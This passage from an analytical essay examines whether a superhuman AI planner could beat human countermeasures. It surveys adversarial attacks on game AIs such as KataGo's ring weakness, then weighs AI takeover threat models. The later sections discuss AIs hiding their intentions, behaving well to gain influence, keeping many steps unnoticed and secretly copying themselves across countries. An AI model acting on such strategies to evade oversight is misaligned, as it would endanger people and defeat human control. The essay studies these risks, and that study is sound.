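Kellin Pelrine, a member of the team and a strong Go player, studied records of the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then available on the KGS Go server, a version of KataGo unconnected to the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically any opponent, including the best programs.

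The attack also works on programs it was not designed for. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, another superhuman program, and other people have used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The adversary itself did less well without further training, winning 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong for the new opponents. A person who understands the idea of the ring can adjust to a different opponent more easily.

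These programs probably share the weakness because they all learned mostly from self-play. A program that plays only copies of itself may seldom encounter a large ring under attack, and if both copies misjudge the ring in the same way, neither exploits the mistake. Wu suggested another cause. The programs' networks process the board in small neighbourhoods, and they might have learned a test for whether a group is safe that fails when the group is large and circular.

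### Three defences

In December 2022 Wu began starting 0.08 per cent of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a per cent. This worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against the May 2023 version, even though KataGo was using only 32 search steps. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that version. Using a variant of the same attack, it won 47 per cent of 400 games when KataGo was using 4,096 search steps.

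*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by much of the same team, tested later versions and two of the team's own defences. In the first defence, the team trained KataGo and an adversary in turn for nine rounds, so that KataGo learned to beat each new attack before facing the next. The table shows how newly trained adversaries did against each version.

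| KataGo version | Adversary's win rate at 4,096 steps | Win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% (10 million steps) |
| May 2023, five months of ring positions | 47% | 17.5% (100,000 steps) |
| December 2023, one year | 65% | 27% (65,536 steps) |
| May 2024, nearly a year and a half | 75% | 56% (65,536 steps) |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% (65,536 steps) |

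The rates show that the defences lowered the success rate without bringing it near zero. They do not show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024, because each version faced a different adversary. The successful attacks in the table all used rings, though the rings differed in size and shape. Tseng and colleagues point out that an amateur could defend against any of them by capturing the small group inside the ring first. KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised against, but did not learn that general rule.

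They also found a new weakness that involved no ring. One adversary set up a position in which the December 2023 version of KataGo gave away two stones for nothing, which revived one of the adversary's dead groups. The adversary won 91 per cent of games when KataGo searched 512 steps, but much less often when it searched further.

To test Wu's explanation, the last defence used a different type of network. Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of a top professional and won two of three games against professionals, but an adversary retrained against it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 steps. The old type of network is therefore not the only cause of the weakness, although a much larger transformer might do better.

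Whether the attack or the defence took more computing depends on which training is counted. The adversary that beat the May 2024 version of KataGo started from the one that had beaten the May 2023 version, and it needed only about 293 more GPU-days (a GPU-day is one graphics processor running for a day). KataGo had trained for about 15,600 GPU-days in the intervening year, roughly fifty times as much, but nearly all of that went into ordinary play. If a few tenths of a per cent of it concerned rings, the defence took perhaps 30 to 80 GPU-days, less than the attack. In the nine-round experiment, too, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them. The attacker's advantage came from moving last, against a version that could no longer change.

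Pelrine found some of the newer attacks harder to copy. With one, he needed over 20 attempts to beat the December 2023 version at 512 steps. With a simpler attack that used a very large ring, he beat the same version at 4,096 steps on his third try. He never got the two-stone trick to work at 256 steps or more.

### The world's best player, with a head start

Nobody seems to have published a comparable attack on the KataGo versions of 2025 and 2026, so it's unclear whether further training has removed the weakness. But in July 2026 the top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo of South Korea, played a three-game match against KataGo in Seoul, starting each game with two extra stones, worth about 18 points. The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered one win a success for Shin, and that some analysts thought a person might need six stones.

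The conditions restricted KataGo. According to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds per move, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move and could not calculate during Shin's turn.

Shin had prepared by studying KataGo, but he did not expect its second move in the first game, and he lost. He told Son, in *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*, that the move was perhaps a one-point mistake, yet it "made all of my preparation over the past month useless." KataGo had no information about his preparation, so it had not chosen the move to upset him.

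For the second game, two days later, he changed his opening. IBTimes Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win* reports that he played a long standard sequence that settled about a quarter of the board in 53 moves, which left KataGo less room to create complications. He had planned to avoid fighting, but Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that he later cut KataGo's large central group in two and won the resulting fight. He won that game by 4.5 points and the third by 11.5.

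These wins came from good Go, and the accounts of them mention no ring. KataGo was still the stronger player in ordinary play. Shin began about 18.5 points ahead on the kind of estimate KataGo makes, so KataGo made up roughly 14 points in the second game and 7 in the third. He said afterwards that he still couldn't be confident of beating it consistently with two stones. Pelrine, a much weaker player than Shin, had given an earlier version nine stones and won because he knew the right weakness.

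### Crowds against OpenAI's Dota 2 programs

Few people had the computing power to train their own adversary, but thousands could try to beat the programs that the AI company OpenAI built for the video game Dota 2. In Dota 2, two teams of five try to destroy each other's base while computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, march between the bases.

OpenAI's first program played one-on-one Dota 2. In August 2017 it beat several leading professionals, including Sumail, a top one-on-one player, who lost 6–0 and called it unbeatable. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that the company then let players at an event try anything they liked against it. They played over 1,000 games and found three kinds of exploit. In one, a player lured the creeps into chasing him around the map until the program's tower fell. In another, he bought items that made him faster at the start, which helped him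 get an early kill. The third, a quick series of attacks in the opening moments, took a lot of skill.

OpenAI thought such faults would be easy to fix in the one-on-one game. Earlier that week a professional had beaten the program by buying an unusual item, so the developers added that purchase to its training. They expected faults in the full game to be harder to fix, because it allows far more strange situations than anyone could add to the training one by one.

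OpenAI Five, OpenAI's team program for Dota 2, lost to professionals in 2018. After much more training, it beat the world champions, OG, 2–0 in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) reports that it played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams in that time, winning 7,215 and losing 42.

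The human team abandoned the game in 3,140 of the program's wins, sometimes before it had properly begun. Excluding those games hardly changes the result, since the program still won 99 per cent of the rest. A more important limit is that the teams played only 2.3 games each on average, which gave most of them little chance to learn. The program also played a restricted version of the game, with only 17 of the 117 available characters.

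Only 29 teams beat the program, but one of them won ten games in a row. According to ONE Esports, this team spread out and attacked along separate routes instead of meeting the program in large fights. Its players blocked the creeps from reaching their base, which made their buildings harder to destroy. They also used invisibility, which the program handled badly, to escape and to attack buildings. Ordinary teams won about one game in 170, so ten straight wins can hardly have been luck.

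Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, said at the time that the program could learn to deal with invisibility, but that more training would not fix weaknesses in the parts programmers had scripted by hand. OpenAI retired the program from competition, so nobody found out how many of the team's tricks would still have worked after more training.

### Libratus and AlphaStar

Libratus, a poker program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University, changed during its match. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against four professionals over 20 days. The professionals compared notes every evening and looked for bets that the program handled badly.

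Libratus had calculated an approximate equilibrium for a simplified game with a limited choice of bet sizes, and it was weakest against sizes missing from that game. Each night it calculated better responses to the missing sizes that the four professionals had used most effectively. Jimmy Chou, one of the four, complained that whenever they found a weakness, it was gone the next day. Libratus won by about $1.77 million in chips.

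The overnight repairs were probably only part of the reason. A program that plays close to equilibrium has fewer large weaknesses to begin with, and Libratus also recalculated its strategy during the later stages of each hand. To separate these effects, the same professionals would have had to play another long match against a copy that was not repaired overnight.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, beat two professionals 5–0 each in private in December 2018. They met a different version in every game, so a weakness they spotted in one might be missing from the next. One of them, Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, played a new version live in January 2019 and won. He repeatedly flew a few units to the edge of its base, and it kept pulling its army back to deal with them. OpenAI (2019) noted that both AlphaStar and its own team program had beaten good professionals in private before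 losing to professionals live.

The live version had a more restricted view of the game and less training, so MaNa's win doesn't prove that he had worked out how to beat the earlier versions. DeepMind later trained AlphaStar against "exploiters", programs built to find its weaknesses. The final version ranked above 99.8 per cent of active players on the game's public server. DeepMind did not tell opponents which player was AlphaStar, so the ranking measured how well it played against people who mostly couldn't prepare for it.

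### Chess engines that start a piece down

In 2020 the grandmaster David Smerdon beat the chess engine Komodo 5–1 in fairly fast games that Komodo started with a handicap, missing one of its knights. He could follow a simple plan of exchanging pieces, since the missing knight mattered more with fewer pieces on the board.

Engines usually choose moves by assuming that the opponent will reply as well as they would. This works in an even game, but an engine that is a knight down may rate every move as losing and do little to make winning harder for the opponent. Shin said that KataGo similarly "doesn't take desperate risks" even when it is behind.

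Developers of the engine Leela Chess Zero have since trained versions specifically for games with missing pieces. These versions keep the position complicated and invite human mistakes, and they have beaten grandmasters in very fast games while a knight down. Grandmasters do better when they have more time. The handicap an engine can overcome therefore depends on how well it is fitted to human opponents as well as how strongly it plays against other engines.

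### How much depended on practice

| Program | Who searched for a weakness, and how many tries they had | Did the program change? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | A program with over 2,000 GPU-days of training | No | Adversary won 97% |
| KataGo, 2022–23 | One expert who had studied the adversary's games | No | Expert won 14 of 15 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | A retrained adversary | Between attacks | Adversary won 56% at 65,536 steps |
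| KataGo, 2026, giving two stones | The top human player, after studying it; 3 games | No changes reported | Shin won 2–1 |
| Dota 2 one-on-one, 2017 | A crowd; over 1,000 games | Between professional matches | Three kinds of exploit |
| OpenAI Five, 2019 | 3,193 teams; 7,257 games | No repairs reported | Program lost 42 games |
| Libratus, 2017 | Four professionals; 120,000 hands | Every night | Program won |
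| AlphaStar, December 2018 | Two professionals; 5 games each | New version every game | Program won 10–0 |
| AlphaStar, January 2019 | One of the same professionals; 1 game | New version | Program lost |
| Komodo without a knight, 2020 | One grandmaster; 6 games | No changes reported | Smerdon won 5–1 |

KataGo is strong evidence that a program with a superhuman record can have a weakness a novice would avoid. The weakness remained after years of public use and three attempts at defence, even when KataGo searched ten million steps. People could exploit it without becoming better at Go than KataGo. It is therefore a mistake to infer from a program's average results that no weaker player can beat it.

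But the searchers had advantages that opponents in a real conflict often lack. Wang and colleagues had a copy of KataGo that they could test as often as they liked, and losing a game did them no harm. KataGo could not detect the attack or change its play in response. In terms of the four conditions for an advantage to erode, the adversary survived every defeat, could see exactly what had gone wrong, and had the computing power and time to try again. The people searching for weaknesses in Libratus had much less success, partly because the program changed between sessions, but also because of poker's different structure and the quality of Libratus's original strategy.

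A single success can still help many people if the program stays the same. About 0.9 per cent of the teams that played OpenAI Five ever beat it. If a hundred such teams try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60 per cent, and that team can then tell the others how it won. If only one team may play and the contest ends when that team loses, the chance of a win is under 1 per cent, even though the program has the same weaknesses.

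## Judging whether a smarter planner could foresee the countermeasures

KataGo often detected the danger from a ring attack only one move before the capture. It could have avoided losing by predicting the attack, or by playing soundly, which means having a good answer to whatever the opponent might do without knowing what he will choose. The argument that a planner could overcome human countermeasures relies mostly on sound play, but most of the evidence is about prediction.

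### Surer of the result than of the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, developed the argument from predictable outcomes in his work on predicting agents smarter than oneself. *Vingean uncertainty*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997. If you could predict Deep Blue's every move, you could play as well as it did by making those moves yourself. A weaker player therefore can't predict its moves, but he can predict that he will lose. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, as a chess program gets stronger, we become more certain that it will win and less certain of its next move.

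Yudkowsky's thought experiment adds a second program, RandomBlue, which picks its moves at random with exactly the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's. You expect the same moves from both programs, yet you expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue. This is because a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably based on something you missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder.

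This argument is about what a weaker observer can know, but it also suggests how the stronger side can plan. A chess program that has found a forced checkmate can win against every legal reply, so it doesn't need to predict which one its opponent will choose. A very capable AI might likewise look for plans that succeed whichever countermeasure people choose.

Such plans can be better even if they look worse on paper. Suppose one plan wins 95 per cent of the time if the opponent replies as predicted and 10 per cent of the time if he doesn't, while another wins 70 per cent of the time against any reply the planner has thought of. If q is the chance that the prediction is right, the first plan is better only when:

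0.95q + 0.10(1 − q) > 0.70, so q > 0.71

A plan that needs several correct predictions in a row is more fragile still, because every one of them has to come true.

The robust plan's 70 per cent chance of winning applies only to replies the planner has thought of. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the opponent does something else, and the plan then always fails, it wins 49 per cent of the time. Within the rules of chess, which define every legal move, this chance of an unforeseen reply is zero. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* points out that a novice can't imagine everything a chess program might do on the board, but knows it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice, however, could upset the board, and the program would have no way to respond.

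Confidence in the outcome should also depend on which opponents the planner's record covers, since KataGo's record against ordinary players did not reveal its vulnerability to the ring attack.

### How opponents stay unpredictable

A planner can model an opponent perfectly and still be surprised if the opponent chooses at random. The opponent may also know something the planner doesn't. The Japanese chose the better route to Lae in 1943, but they didn't know about the new American bombing technique. People leave many clues to their secrets, and a smarter planner needs fewer of them, but even the smartest planner can't work out a secret that has left no clues.

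Opponents can also invent countermeasures. The best answer to this objection is that a more inventive planner could think of them first, since a good engineer could imagine someone putting chicken wire over a window. But thinking of a countermeasure is easier than judging how likely it is, and a planner who has listed ten thousand possible countermeasures can't prepare separately for each.

Finally, people react to being predicted. A planner can keep a forecast secret but usually has to act on it, and the opponent may see the action and change his mind. The planner can try to allow for that, but the opponent can anticipate that too, as in the choice between the two roads.

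### Betts and Hoel

In a 2000 article, the American political scientist Richard Betts asked whether strategy is an illusion. One doubt he examined was that war is so complex and open to chance that results have little to do with plans. He didn't fully accept this, because if nothing about a war were predictable, a government would have no more reason to avoid one than to start one. He favoured simple strategies, which have fewer parts that can fail.

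Betts also discussed leaders who deceive themselves, organisations that pursue their own goals, and politicians who compromise until a plan no longer makes sense. The best objection to applying his doubts to an AI planner is that it might suffer less from these problems. But its human opponents would still have them, which can make their actions harder to predict. A planner who expected Kluge to make his best move in Normandy would have been wrong, because Hitler overruled him.

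Erik Hoel, an American neuroscientist, argues in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario* that no intelligence can be good at every class of problem, because getting better at some tasks makes it worse at others. The best reply is that a planner only has to be good at the problems that arise in its contest, and can build specialised tools for the rest, as people do with chess engines.

Hoel then assumes, for the sake of argument, a machine a hundred times smarter than people at everything they do. He says he could still beat it at chess if it had only a king and pawns. He is right, but the machine would lose because it had too few pieces. Perfect foresight would let it predict the loss but not prevent it.

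He also asks how a machine could conquer the world if it can't predict next week's weather. A reader replied in the comments that you don't need to predict the weather if your plan works in any weather. This is Yudkowsky's point again, and it has the same limit, because an adversary, unlike the weather, looks for the flaw in your plan.

### Predicting choices in the laboratory

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) tested how well a language model can predict people's choices. They collected 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people had made about 10.7 million choices, and rewrote them as text. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B to predict these choices took about five days on one processor and produced a model they called Centaur.

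Binz and colleagues held back a tenth of the participants for the main test. They gave Centaur each person's choices so far, and it assigned probabilities to the next choice. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability given to the choice the person made, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, the original Llama 0.58, and specialised psychological models 0.56. A score of 0.44 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.44), or 64 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for the specialised models. Centaur beat these models in all but one experiment.

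It also did better than Llama on logical reasoning, which its training didn't include. The typical probabilities there were about 19 per cent for it and 15 per cent for Llama. These figures aren't comparable with the 64 per cent, because experiments differ in how many answers people can give.

In another test, using four economic games, Centaur predicted human players' responses with 64 per cent accuracy, but those of an artificial player with matching statistics with only 35 per cent. Binz and colleagues count this as a success, because the people in the original study had the same difficulty. For a planner, the result suggests that a model that predicts people well may be much less accurate for an opponent who uses AI to choose his replies.

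*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested Centaur on the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by a hidden rule that changes without notice. This test was not in Centaur's training, and a specialised model predicted people's choices better than Centaur did. When Centaur took the test itself, it kept following the old rule after a change much more often than people do. A planner who used it to simulate opponents would therefore have underestimated how quickly they adapt, at least on this task.

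The people in these experiments had no reason to mislead Centaur, and most chose from a short list. The results show that ordinary human choices have regularities a machine can learn, but not whether those regularities would last once people knew someone was exploiting them.

### Forecasting tournaments

Forecasting tournaments ask about real events, and AI has improved quickly at them. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares a team of the best AI programs, or bots, with a team of professional human forecasters. A score of zero means they did equally well, and a negative score means the people did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

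| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935), and four of the ten professionals still finished ahead of every bot. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI came first in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to people and bots, in September 2026. Other AIs came second and fifth.

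Claims that AI matches "superforecasters", the people with the best forecasting records, are more disputed. In July the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a tie on the institute's own test. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human scores come from a single exercise in 2024, while the AI systems have kept improving. Good Judgment has a financial interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but a live contest would be better evidence.

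Some of the test's questions come from prediction markets, and entrants can see the market price. In a pseudonymous analysis, *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone had beaten that price. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the market price, and none did better once Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters didn't beat it either. This could mean that little predictable information remained, or that the scores so far are too noisy to reveal a small advantage.

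Whether a rival will field a known weapon by a given date is a typical tournament question, so these skills would help a planner estimate response times. But the Cup's subjects also include whether a legislature will restrict data centres, and a legislature doesn't change its vote to defeat a forecaster. Somebody also has to think of the question. In early 1943 a British analyst might have asked when U-boats would get a receiver for the new radar, but he probably wouldn't have thought to ask whether the German navy would blame its old receivers and order crews to switch them off.

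### Nuclear crises between language models

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which the players did have opponents who could respond. Three language models played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games, totaling 329 turns. Each turn, the two models in a game assessed the situation and forecast each other's next move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had decided.

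The models chose from 30 actions, which Payne scored on a scale hidden from the models. Returning to the starting position scored 0, nuclear signalling 125, limited nuclear use 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000.

| Forecaster | Average error | Within 50 points | 200 or more points too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85 | 66% | 6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97 | 59% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 149 | 51% | 8% |

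These errors would be easier to interpret alongside the score of a simple rule, such as always predicting that the opponent will repeat its last move. Such a rule might do well in a game where players often repeat themselves.

The failures that mattered most also don't show up in the averages. GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and lost all four against the other models. In games with a deadline, it escalated sharply and won six of eight. In one of these, Claude was well ahead on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakness. Claude forecast a nuclear demonstration, which scores 250, but GPT-5.2 chose a strategic nuclear threat, which scores 850, and won.

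Gemini made a similar mistake in another game. It predicted a conventional attack from GPT-5.2, which instead chose a large nuclear campaign. The game's rules sometimes change a move by accident, and this one was raised to all-out war. Payne describes all-out war as GPT-5.2's own choice in some footnotes, but either action went far beyond Gemini's forecast.

Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 built its reputation for restraint on purpose. The games therefore show that a forecaster can be wrong when a player breaks its pattern, but not that a player can plan to be misread. A forecaster might still have foreseen the change, because both sides knew the deadline and it could have asked what a losing player would do with nothing left to lose. Claude and Gemini relied too much on past behaviour and too little on incentives, and a better planner could correct that.

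The models were also poor at adapting. Claude usually did what it announced at low levels of escalation, but went further than it had announced in 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones. Its opponents could see its recent announcements and actions side by side but failed to adjust, though people might have noticed the pattern sooner.

Twenty-one games are too few for precise comparisons. The games with deadlines also had different stories, so the deadline may not be the only cause of the change. All three models have since been superseded. None was vastly more capable than the others, and the fixed list of actions left no room for a new countermeasure. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) used a simpler nuclear game to test whether the language of the prompt changes the decisions of nine models. To isolate this effect, it removed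 the effects of the opponent's behaviour, so it can't show how models respond to one another.

### Which countermeasures a planner could foresee

Countermeasures are easiest to foresee when the opponent already knows them, needs a long time to prepare them, and has few alternatives. Missile silos take years to build and are visible in satellite pictures. If a convoy has two possible routes, the planner has only two possibilities to consider. The tournament results suggest that AI can already estimate the chances of such events about as well as good human forecasters, and a more capable system might do better. A wrong first estimate does limited harm because the planner has time to correct it.

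A foreseeable response is harder to plan around when the adversary can adopt it just by giving an order. Anyone could have guessed that Russian drones might fly higher to escape machine guns, but Russia could make the change as soon as it chose to. Predicting such a response helps only if the planner has prepared for it in advance.

The hardest countermeasures to foresee are new ones that many people are looking for independently. Centaur predicts crowds well because most people make fairly typical choices. But a countermeasure can come from one unusual person and spread by imitation, so a planner who is right about nearly everybody can still miss it. Dozens of Ukrainian companies were working on ways to stop the jet drones, so Russia could reasonably expect one of them to find an improvement, much as a chess player expects to lose to Deep Blue. To prepare a specific response, Russia also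 had to know which company would succeed and how.

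## Judging whether an AI could win before anyone adapted

A planner doesn't have to foresee a countermeasure that arrives after the contest is over. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to let one actor dominate the world. An actor with such a lead no longer has to worry about adaptation, because nobody else can stop it.

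### Arguments for a quick win

In each of the main arguments that a hostile AI would win, its opponents lack at least one of the four conditions for adaptation: survival, notice, means and time.

Bostrom's argument relied mostly on the AI's superior abilities. According to Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes post *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined an AI far better than people at research, persuasion, planning and making money, which could also develop weapons that no army could match. Such an AI would avoid any takeover attempt that people might detect and stop. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that its methods might depend on science people don't yet have, and that people would get only one try because nobody would be left to learn from a failure.

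Karnofsky thinks AIs could win without being more intelligent than people, provided there were enough of them. Training an AI takes much more computing than running it, so a company that has just trained one can use the same computers to run many copies:

Number of copies = computing used for training ÷ computing needed to run one copy for a year

If an AI could do any job a person can do remotely, he estimates that several hundred million copies of it could run for about a year each. That is over 1,000 times the number of Google employees, and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. The estimate depends heavily on how much computing each copy needs. If a copy needed 100 times as much as he assumed, there would be several million, still more than the active and reserve members of the American armed forces.

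These copies would be a threat only if they worked together against people. Karnofsky assumes that they would and leaves the reasons to other posts. He also accepts that if the danger became obvious, people could attack or shut down the places where most of the servers are. He expects a large population of AIs to find some protection from this, but that is a guess, and the AIs would probably need to hide their intentions while they did it.

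### Twenty steps that nobody notices

The more steps a plan has, the harder it is to keep secret. If a plan has 20 independent steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of going unnoticed, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, since nobody knows the real odds.

| Independent steps | Each 95% likely to go unnoticed | Each 99% likely to go unnoticed |
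|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% |
| 200 | under 0.01% | 13% |

The bottom row could represent ten copies that each take 20 steps. Using more copies therefore makes secrecy harder, because each one that does something suspicious gives people another chance to notice.

But this arithmetic can overstate how hard secrecy is. The steps may not be independent, since a monitoring system that misses one step will probably miss others like it. People may also notice something and fail to act on it, as Bomber Command did with Monica. If only one detection in four leads to an effective response, the plan with 20 steps, each with a 95 per cent chance of going undetected, has a 78 per cent chance of avoiding an effective response.

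An AI could also take very few suspicious steps. Karnofsky compares a takeover to a revolution, in which people mostly don't attack the government until they see a chance to win together. He expects some warning signs but doubts they would give people enough time. AIs that behaved well while companies installed them throughout the economy would gain numbers and influence without having to hide anything.

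### Ten years of research in one

A faster AI has less need for secrecy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) imagine 10,000 copies of an AI working together, each doing first-rate AI research at 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to a million researchers. Even if overall progress were only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. If other governments needed two years to put a countermeasure into general use, the leading project would make 20 years of progress in the meantime.

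In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to begin improving itself in this way within two to ten years. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it more likely that AI will take over AI research gradually. The AI Futures Project replies that progress can be continuous and still very fast. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how many months people would have to respond.

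Faster research doesn't speed up everything else by the same amount. An AI might design a weapon in an afternoon, but people or machines would still have to obtain the materials and build it. Ukraine had interceptor designs long before it had enough working interceptors. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that building robots and refitting factories would slow AI down, though it expects AI to help with both.

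### Defenders who also have AI

Narayanan and Kapoor object to comparing AI with people who have no AI. They care about power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings, and people have always gained power by using tools. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people using AI. Chess is an exception, because a person working with a chess program can hardly improve on its moves. But they think few real tasks are like chess.

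They also make the testable prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events such as elections. This was still true in the summer of 2026, but barely, since the best programs had matched Metaculus's professional forecasters.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organisations adopt AI slowly. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they concede that this gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to change its procedures. Safety then depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more. They point out that automated tools have long found software flaws on a scale no person could match. Attackers could use these tools too, but defenders had better access to their own systems, and software became more secure.

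They acknowledge that attackers had the advantage for a time in the early years of the internet, and that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended now. The growing backlog of unpatched flaws in open-source software is another reason to worry, because finding flaws with AI has not been enough to get them fixed.

Kapoor and Narayanan also say that rivals can match the leading AI models within months. If so, an AI trying to win alone would have to do it before rivals caught up. But a short lead may be enough if research speeds up greatly. If research ran at ten times the usual rate, a six-month lead would amount to five years of ordinary progress, unless rivals sped up too.

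The AI Futures Project answers that Narayanan and Kapoor look too much at cautious institutions. Hospitals rarely use AI to predict sepsis, but one study found that 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT when making clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals. In the group's forecast, the adopters that matter most are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so their argument about slow adoption doesn't cover armed forces.

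Rapid adoption of AI would also give defenders better tools, but only if those AIs stayed on their side. Karnofsky argues that spreading AI among many companies and governments creates no balance of power if the AIs coordinate against people. Using systems from several makers would reduce this risk, though perhaps not by much if the systems share weaknesses, as the Go programs did.

### Plans that take years

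One answer is to give defenders AIs that don't make long-term plans. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, distinguish AIs that produce work people can judge on its own merits, such as a program or a bridge design, from AIs that pursue a strategy over years. They argue that an AI with long-term goals should be compared with people helped by AIs with short-term goals, and that people would lose control only if the long-term AI were much more powerful than those people and their AIs combined.

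Barak and Edelman doubt that an AI could win before anyone adapted, because intelligence helps less as a plan extends further into the future. Better computers have improved weather forecasts for the next few days, but at longer ranges a complex model has little advantage over a simple one. They expect the same of companies and countries, where many people's choices affect the result.

They support this with Swedish army entrance tests. Doctors scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, and chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees about 0.85, though the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about AI because medical schools select students partly by academic ability, while companies look for other qualities in an executive. The scores also come from the ordinary range of human ability, so they can't show what a much larger difference would do.

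A faster planner may not have to predict as far ahead. If an AI could do in a week what would take people two years, it would have to predict only a week of events. A reader of the essay also objected that the AI needs to find just one plan that works, so showing that most elaborate plans fail isn't enough.

Barak and Edelman also argue that it is hard to train an AI to plan for the long term. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an AI succeeds in 36 per cent of attempts at a 20-step task but only 0.6 per cent at a 100-step task, so it gets little useful feedback from the longer one. They wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model. Developers have since trained AI agents to carry out much longer tasks, so this limit looks less firm, but those tasks last hours, while a long-term plan can last years.

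### Sabotage before the project succeeds

Other governments could act before an AI project gave its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, starting with spying and covert interference. If that fails, they expect open cyberattacks and perhaps physical attacks on data centres. The threat of sabotage alone might deter the project.

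Rivals would have a reason to act whether or not they expected the project's owner to keep control of the AI, because losing control would endanger everyone and keeping it would leave rivals at the owner's mercy. They could respond with sabotage, since a state can damage a data centre even if it can't build an equally good AI. Putting the data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, which would give rivals more time.

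The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that rival governments already deter each other from pursuing superintelligence. He argues that deterrence would work only if a government believed that a rival took superintelligence seriously and would try to stop that government from building it, and that the attempt would either succeed or lead to total war.

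He adds that states have rarely made preventive attacks. North Korea built nuclear weapons because it correctly judged that nobody would go far enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it didn't do so. Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, but neither Iraq nor Syria had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. The leading AI projects are in the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons.

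Mowshowitz also thinks that sabotage might delay a project by only a few months and would get harder as AIs took over more of the work and checked it for errors. But if Kapoor and Narayanan are right about how quickly rivals catch up, a delay of that length might erase the leader's whole advantage. The rival who then took the lead could still build the same thing, and the others would have to sabotage that project too.

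MAIM works best against a large project that other states can see. If an AI had already secretly copied itself to computers in many countries, those states would have no single site to attack, and might not agree that there was anything to attack.

### Nuclear deterrence

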